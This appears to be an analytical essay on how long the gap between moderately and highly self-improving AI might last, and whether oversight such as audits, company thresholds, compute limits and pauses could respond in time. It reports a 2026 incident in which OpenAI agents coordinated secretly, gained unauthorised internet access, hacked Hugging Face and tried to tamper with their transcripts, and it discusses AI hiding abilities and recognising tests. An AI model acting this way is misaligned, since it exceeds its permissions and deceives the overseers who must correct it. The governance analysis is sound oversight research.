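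If AI counts as a mediocre self-improver once it adds noticeably to progress, then by these dates that stage has lasted at least about half a year, and no great self-improver has appeared. This rules out a gap of an hour, five days or a month. On that definition, the early acceleration Christiano predicted in *Takeoff Speeds* has also happened, in a form that people could see and measure.

Yudkowsky can still defend his estimate of one month by choosing a later starting point. On Christiano's schedule, the gap is one month only if it starts with a mediocre system that already makes research about 20 times as fast, and no existing system comes close. If Yudkowsky means the moment just before improvement can sustain itself, nobody knows whether that moment has come. He never claimed that AI would give no help at all before the end, so the past year is weaker evidence against his estimate than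 the table might suggest.

The record fits Christiano's schedule surprisingly well. On the curve he sketched in 2021, the speed-up takes 5.9 months to rise from 1.2x to 1.7x, and the AI Futures Project's estimates of 1.2x and 1.7x are six months apart. The match is partly luck, because it disappears if the true speed-up in November was 1.3x or 2.4x instead of 1.7x.

Two points can also fit very different futures. The next table shows three, each of which passes through 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November.

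| What happens next | Speed-up after six months | Time until 11x |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up keeps rising by 0.5 every six months | 2.2x | 9 years |
| AI's contribution keeps doubling every 3.3 months | 3.5x | 13 months |
| Progress follows Christiano's schedule | 3x | 12 months |

An 11x speed-up means AI contributes ten times as much as human researchers do, if the two contributions simply add up. The straight line reaches 11x around 2036, and the other two curves reach it in late 2027. Counting from May 2026, the whole gap is nearly ten years on the straight line and about a year and a half on the other two. A jump to a new kind of AI, of the sort Byrnes expects, could end the gap earlier on any of the three.

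By May 2027 the straight line would be at 2.2x and the other two curves at 3x or more. METR's present range of 1.3x to 3x is too wide to distinguish them reliably. A more precise measure could do so, especially if laboratories published their scores for unreleased models and the computing power they use for experiments. Without that, outsiders may not learn which curve is right until much of the remaining gap has passed.

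## How much time the gap leaves for oversight

A six-month gap sounds like six months in which people can act, but a response takes time too. Somebody has to notice a dangerous change in AI, confirm that it is real, decide what to do, do it, and check that it worked. The time to spare is

time to spare = gap − (noticing + confirming + deciding + acting + checking).

If the result is negative, a great self-improver arrives before people have finished responding to the mediocre one. Events in 2026 show how long most of these steps took in practice.

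### How long each step takes

A company can take months to notice a failure even when the evidence is on its own computers. The earliest of three real-world incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

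One safeguard was missing for even longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

Governments may find out later than companies do that AI research has been automated. Companies first use new AI systems for research inside their own laboratories, so they could automate much of that research without outsiders seeing it, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which figures companies have to report. A government can't respond until it knows what happened, so any delay in telling it uses up part of the gap, even if the company reacts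 at once.

Confirming is faster when the evaluators want only a rough answer. For a preliminary check of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, plus its scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. METR's full assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took far longer. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, Brinsa reports, and published a week later. Covering several companies also adds work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the month ending 16 March and came out on 19 May.

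A company can decide in about a week that it has met a threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and on 10 November it told them that it had met it. Legislatures are much slower. US senators including John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on AI standards in November 2023. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that nearly three years later Klobuchar promised to advance AI legislation "immediately" after the August recess.

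The time needed to act depends on the action. A laboratory can stop a training run within a day, but rebuilding its security takes longer. Anthropic considered moving sensitive work onto isolated networks and became sceptical that this was feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. If the remedy is to train a safer model, the training run alone may take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note.

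The table lists the same time for the last step, checking a remedy, as for confirming a problem. This is an assumption, because nobody has published a good example of the last step.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 days | 3 months |
| Confirming | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Deciding, within a company | 1 week | 1 week |
| Acting, by pausing research | 1 day | 1 day |
| Checking | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
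| Total | 5½ weeks | 9 months |

Neither total includes the time needed to pass a new law, build a new data centre or retrain a model. The fast column also combines the best times from unrelated cases, and the two days for noticing were possible only because another company had found a problem first. A response would probably take longer if the responders had to find the evidence themselves.

A laboratory can save time by pausing as soon as it suspects a problem and checking whether it is real during the pause. It then needs only a few days to stop the danger from growing, but it has to accept some pauses for false alarms.

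### From July to November

The best-documented response so far concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. Anthropic assessed them in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and METR reviewed two sections of that assessment.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in the Risk Report | 0 |
| 12 August | METR's access to internal data begins | 28 |
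| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report | 30 |
| 20 October | METR publishes a light review of the misalignment section | 97 |
| 29 October | METR's access ends | 106 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the section on automated research | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met its acceleration threshold | 118 |

The eleven weeks of access explain only part of the delay. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. That review used only Anthropic's own document, but it still appeared 67 days after the company published the document. Reviewers have to read a 186-page report, write up their conclusions and give the company a chance to redact them.

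In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this possible warning almost four months after the models' cut-off date, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The delay probably did no harm this time, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

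Anthropic argued in its February report that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because it overlooked the acceleration that could come before full automation. By the time METR published its summary on 8 May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

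A 113-day review becomes less useful as research speeds up. On Christiano's illustrative schedule, where each doubling of research speed takes half as long as the last, a review of the AI that doubles research speed would appear when the speed-up was about 2.9x. If the review began at a speed-up of 4x, the speed-up would exceed 10x by publication. If it began at 6x, the speed-up would exceed 80x, and the review would be mostly out of date. A two-week check would stay much more current. Research would go from 4x to 4.3x during the check, or from 20x to about 32x if the check began later.

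The problem remains if research stops accelerating but stays fast. At a steady ten times the former pace, research would make ten months' worth of progress during a one-month review, and about three years' worth during a 113-day review. AI could help reviewers by running tests and reading transcripts, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and interviews or negotiations over redactions would still happen at human speed.

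### What fits into five days, a month, six months or two years

The next table compares the response times with four possible gaps.

| Gap | What fits | What people have to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | A pause in response to a signal that somebody is already watching for | Which signal counts, who can order the pause and whether rivals will join it |
| 1 month | A two-week outside check and a company's decision to pause | The evaluators' access, and the conditions for resuming work |
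| 6 months | The fast response, with time to try again if the first remedy fails | New laws, international agreements and isolated networks |
| 2 years | The slow response twice, and perhaps emergency legislation | Treaties and ways to verify them |

On these figures, an hour and a month are both too short for a complete response, since even the fast version takes five and a half weeks. In this limited sense, Yudkowsky is right that the difference matters little. But it does matter to a company that only wants to pause and investigate, because the first four steps of the fast response take about 24 days, so the company could pause with almost a week of the month left.

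The time it takes to notice a problem matters most when the gap is six months. If noticing takes two days, a company could complete the fast response more than four times within the gap. If it takes three months, half the gap has passed before anyone starts to confirm the problem, and a full outside assessment would take up nearly all the rest. In a six-month gap, better monitoring would therefore help more than faster decisions by the company. In a two-year gap, a three-month delay takes up only an eighth of the time.

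All of this assumes that the response starts at the beginning of the gap. On Christiano's schedule, people who become concerned only when research is already running at ten times its old speed have less than two and a half months before it reaches 128 times.

### Whether people would use the time

Yudkowsky expects little from a longer gap, more because of how people behave than because of how fast they act. One reason is that people may misread a warning. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he imagined a weak AI that partly understands its situation and starts avoiding things its operators would object to. The operators are pleased because the AI seems to have learned what they want.

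People can also understand a warning and still do little about it. Yudkowsky's example was Covid, when American regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Politicians never discussed many of the measures he thought obvious. He also doubted that a small disaster produces a proportionate response. He argued that if someone had flown a light aircraft into a building and killed a hundred people before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the world would not have reacted a tenth as strongly as it did to those attacks.

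Competition is a further obstacle, because a developer that stops may only let another go first. Anthropic's investor documents give this argument some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as showing that Anthropic considers recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals without it.

The last reason is that visible warnings might become rarer as AI systems become more dangerous. A system that can hide some of what it does, but expects people to catch the rest, has reason to do nothing suspicious. That reason disappears once the system is confident that nobody will catch it. A month without warnings would therefore be poor evidence of safety. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but it lists two relevant limitations of its analysis: models may recognise tests more often than it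 believes, and relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

A case from the summer of 2026 fits both sides of the dispute. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents obtained unauthorised internet access, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Yudkowsky had predicted attempts at concealment. But the agents failed to hide what they had done, so people learned about the problem from systems far short of superintelligence, as one would expect on Christiano's gradual view.

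The warnings of 2026 have also led to some action. Anthropic searched its transcripts within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and outside evaluators got more access. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government for a way to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. But so far people have responded mostly with investigations and proposals. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

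Weaker systems can also help with safety research, and how much they can help depends heavily on the length of the gap. Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers and AI lets each of them work ten times as fast. In an hour they do as much as one unaided person does in six weeks. In a month they do 83 years of such work, and in six months 500 years. Some of this work has to wait for experiments, and Yudkowsky would doubt that it is enough to make a much more capable system safe. The laboratory also has to assign people and computing power to safety instead of to the next model. Even so, a gap of a month should allow more useful safety research than a gap of an hour.

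The other reply is that people can decide what to do before they are under pressure. Governments had to improvise much of their response to Covid. If people agree in advance which measurement triggers which action, acting takes less courage and doesn't require a new debate. But they need a measurement they trust, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

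### How short a gap each measure could handle

The table gives rough estimates, based on the durations above, of the shortest gap in which each of the main proposals could still stop or slow research. The estimates leave out time for checking, since people can do that during a pause.

| Measure | As things stood in late 2026 | With everything prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set by a company | 4 months | 10 days |
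| Outside audits every three to six months | 5 to 7 months | No shorter without more frequent audits |
| Outside auditors permanently inside the company | 4 months, the time a new assessment takes | 3½ weeks, or a few days if they can order a pause |
| Legal limit on research computing | Over 2 years | A few days |
| Pause by one company | 3½ weeks | A few days |
| Pause by all leading developers | Over 2 years | A few days |

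#### Anthropic's threshold

Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects the pace of progress to double and can plausibly attribute the doubling to automated research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The word "expect" allows a determination before any model meets the threshold, and Anthropic used it that way. Its filing of 10 November based the determination on future models and the company's overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

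An alarm based on a forecast doesn't have to wait for an outside review, so the threshold could work in a gap of about ten days if the precautions were ready and took effect automatically. But METR says the July models may have crossed the early-warning level, and if they did, up to 118 days passed before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Four days before the announcement, Cotra had concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

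The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic put three new versions of it into effect between 29 April and 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). The August Risk Report has a section on changes to the threshold for automated research. Some revision is reasonable, since nobody knew in 2023 what the warning signs would look like. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to move a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. A six-month gap leaves plenty of time to do that, while in a ten-day gap a company would probably have to follow its existing policy.

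#### Continuous outside access

Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish its risk reports every three to six months. If a dangerous change happens at a random time, the next cut-off date is therefore one and a half to three months away, on average. Outside review comes 113 days after the cut-off, or five to seven months after the change. A gap of less than half a year would usually end before a periodic audit of this kind reached outside review.

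Evaluators who are always present avoid most of that delay. They can learn what normal results look like, start work the day a new model appears inside the company, and skip negotiations over access. Chan and colleagues compare them to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They also suggest that outsiders could evaluate systems before companies use them internally. Such early evaluation matters because, according to an observation Mowshowitz relays, Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when one counts unreleased models.

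Anthropic appears willing to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, so this measure may be easier to introduce than the others. Its value depends on the terms. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves during its autumn assessment. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review but removed nothing. An auditor who can see everything but needs the company's consent to warn anyone speeds up confirmation but doesn't ensure that a decision follows. The same auditor could be useful in a gap of a few days if given the power to order a short pause.

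#### Limits on research computing

Limiting the computing power used for research would slow every later step. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, together with procedures for pausing particular research workloads in an emergency. Data centre operators can stop a workload quickly, so a limit already in force could work in a gap of a few days. Passing a law and setting up inspections after the gap had begun would probably take more than two years.

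A limit on the chips used for AI research might have to be severe. Once AI does nearly all the research, the labour runs on chips, as the experiments do. Under Greenblatt's equation for software progress, halving the chips for both would then halve the pace, so undoing a tenfold speed-up would require a 90 per cent cut. If the limit covered only experiments, it would have to remove over 99 per cent of their chips. Inspectors would also have to tell research apart from services to customers, which may run on the same machines.

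Chan and colleagues also raise a gentler rule, which would limit how much AI's abilities can grow in a given period. This would lengthen the gap rather than speed up people's response. On Christiano's schedule, research goes from 2x to 128x in less than a year. If a rule allowed one doubling of research speed every six months, those six doublings would take three years, long enough to complete the slow response four times. Measurements would have to be much more frequent than every six months, because a laboratory could otherwise use up several years' allowance before the first check.

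#### A pause

Several people and organisations, including Christiano, have asked for a pause or a way to arrange one. In June 2026, Anthropic called on the major AI powers to build a coordinated mechanism to slow or pause the most advanced development, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Warns AI May Soon Build Itself, Calls for Global Pause Mechanism* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

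A company can pause on its own within a day of deciding to, but how much the pause achieves depends on the company's lead. If the nearest rival is three months behind and keeps going, the pause gains at most three months before the rival has an equally capable system, perhaps with weaker precautions. Three months is long enough for a fast response, including the check at the end, so a leading company could do useful work in a short pause. It is too short for a full outside assessment followed by a second one to check the remedy.

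A pause by all the leading developers doesn't have this weakness, but it requires agreement among companies and probably among governments, and each party must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Chan and colleagues recommend developing the verification tools now, before any agreement exists. A joint pause could start within days if the tools and the agreement were already in place, but even a two-year gap might be too short to create them, given how slowly governments have moved so far.

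#### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. People running AI laboratories rarely join outside critics in proposing controls on their own research. Besides audits and limits, Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard figures, such as how much of their research AI performs and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also want governments to write emergency plans, rehearse them in war games and learn to use AI safely in their own work.

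They reason that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A rehearsed plan with clear triggers could help even if the gap lasts only days. Under the reporting rules, a change in the trend stands out only after at least several months of data. Legal and physical safeguards can take years, so they help in a short gap only if governments started on them long before.

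The paper's own calculation suggests more time than Yudkowsky's month. If returns to research stay at the levels measured in three areas of AI, and no other bottleneck appears, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. That is enough time for the slow response to happen twice, but not for a law that takes as long as the 2023 Senate bill. The calculation also starts at full automation, when AI may already have sped up research considerably. A government that waited until then would have missed the part of the gap when AI advances during a month of review only as much as it used to in a few months.

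Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these powers could do harm. A badly designed system might let a government slow every company except one it favours, and any delay would postpone medical and other benefits. These risks are reasons to settle in public, before an emergency, who can order a pause, on what evidence and for how long. A pause that expires after 30 days unless evaluators confirm the problem would leave time for a two-week check and a decision, and would limit the delay from a false alarm to a month.
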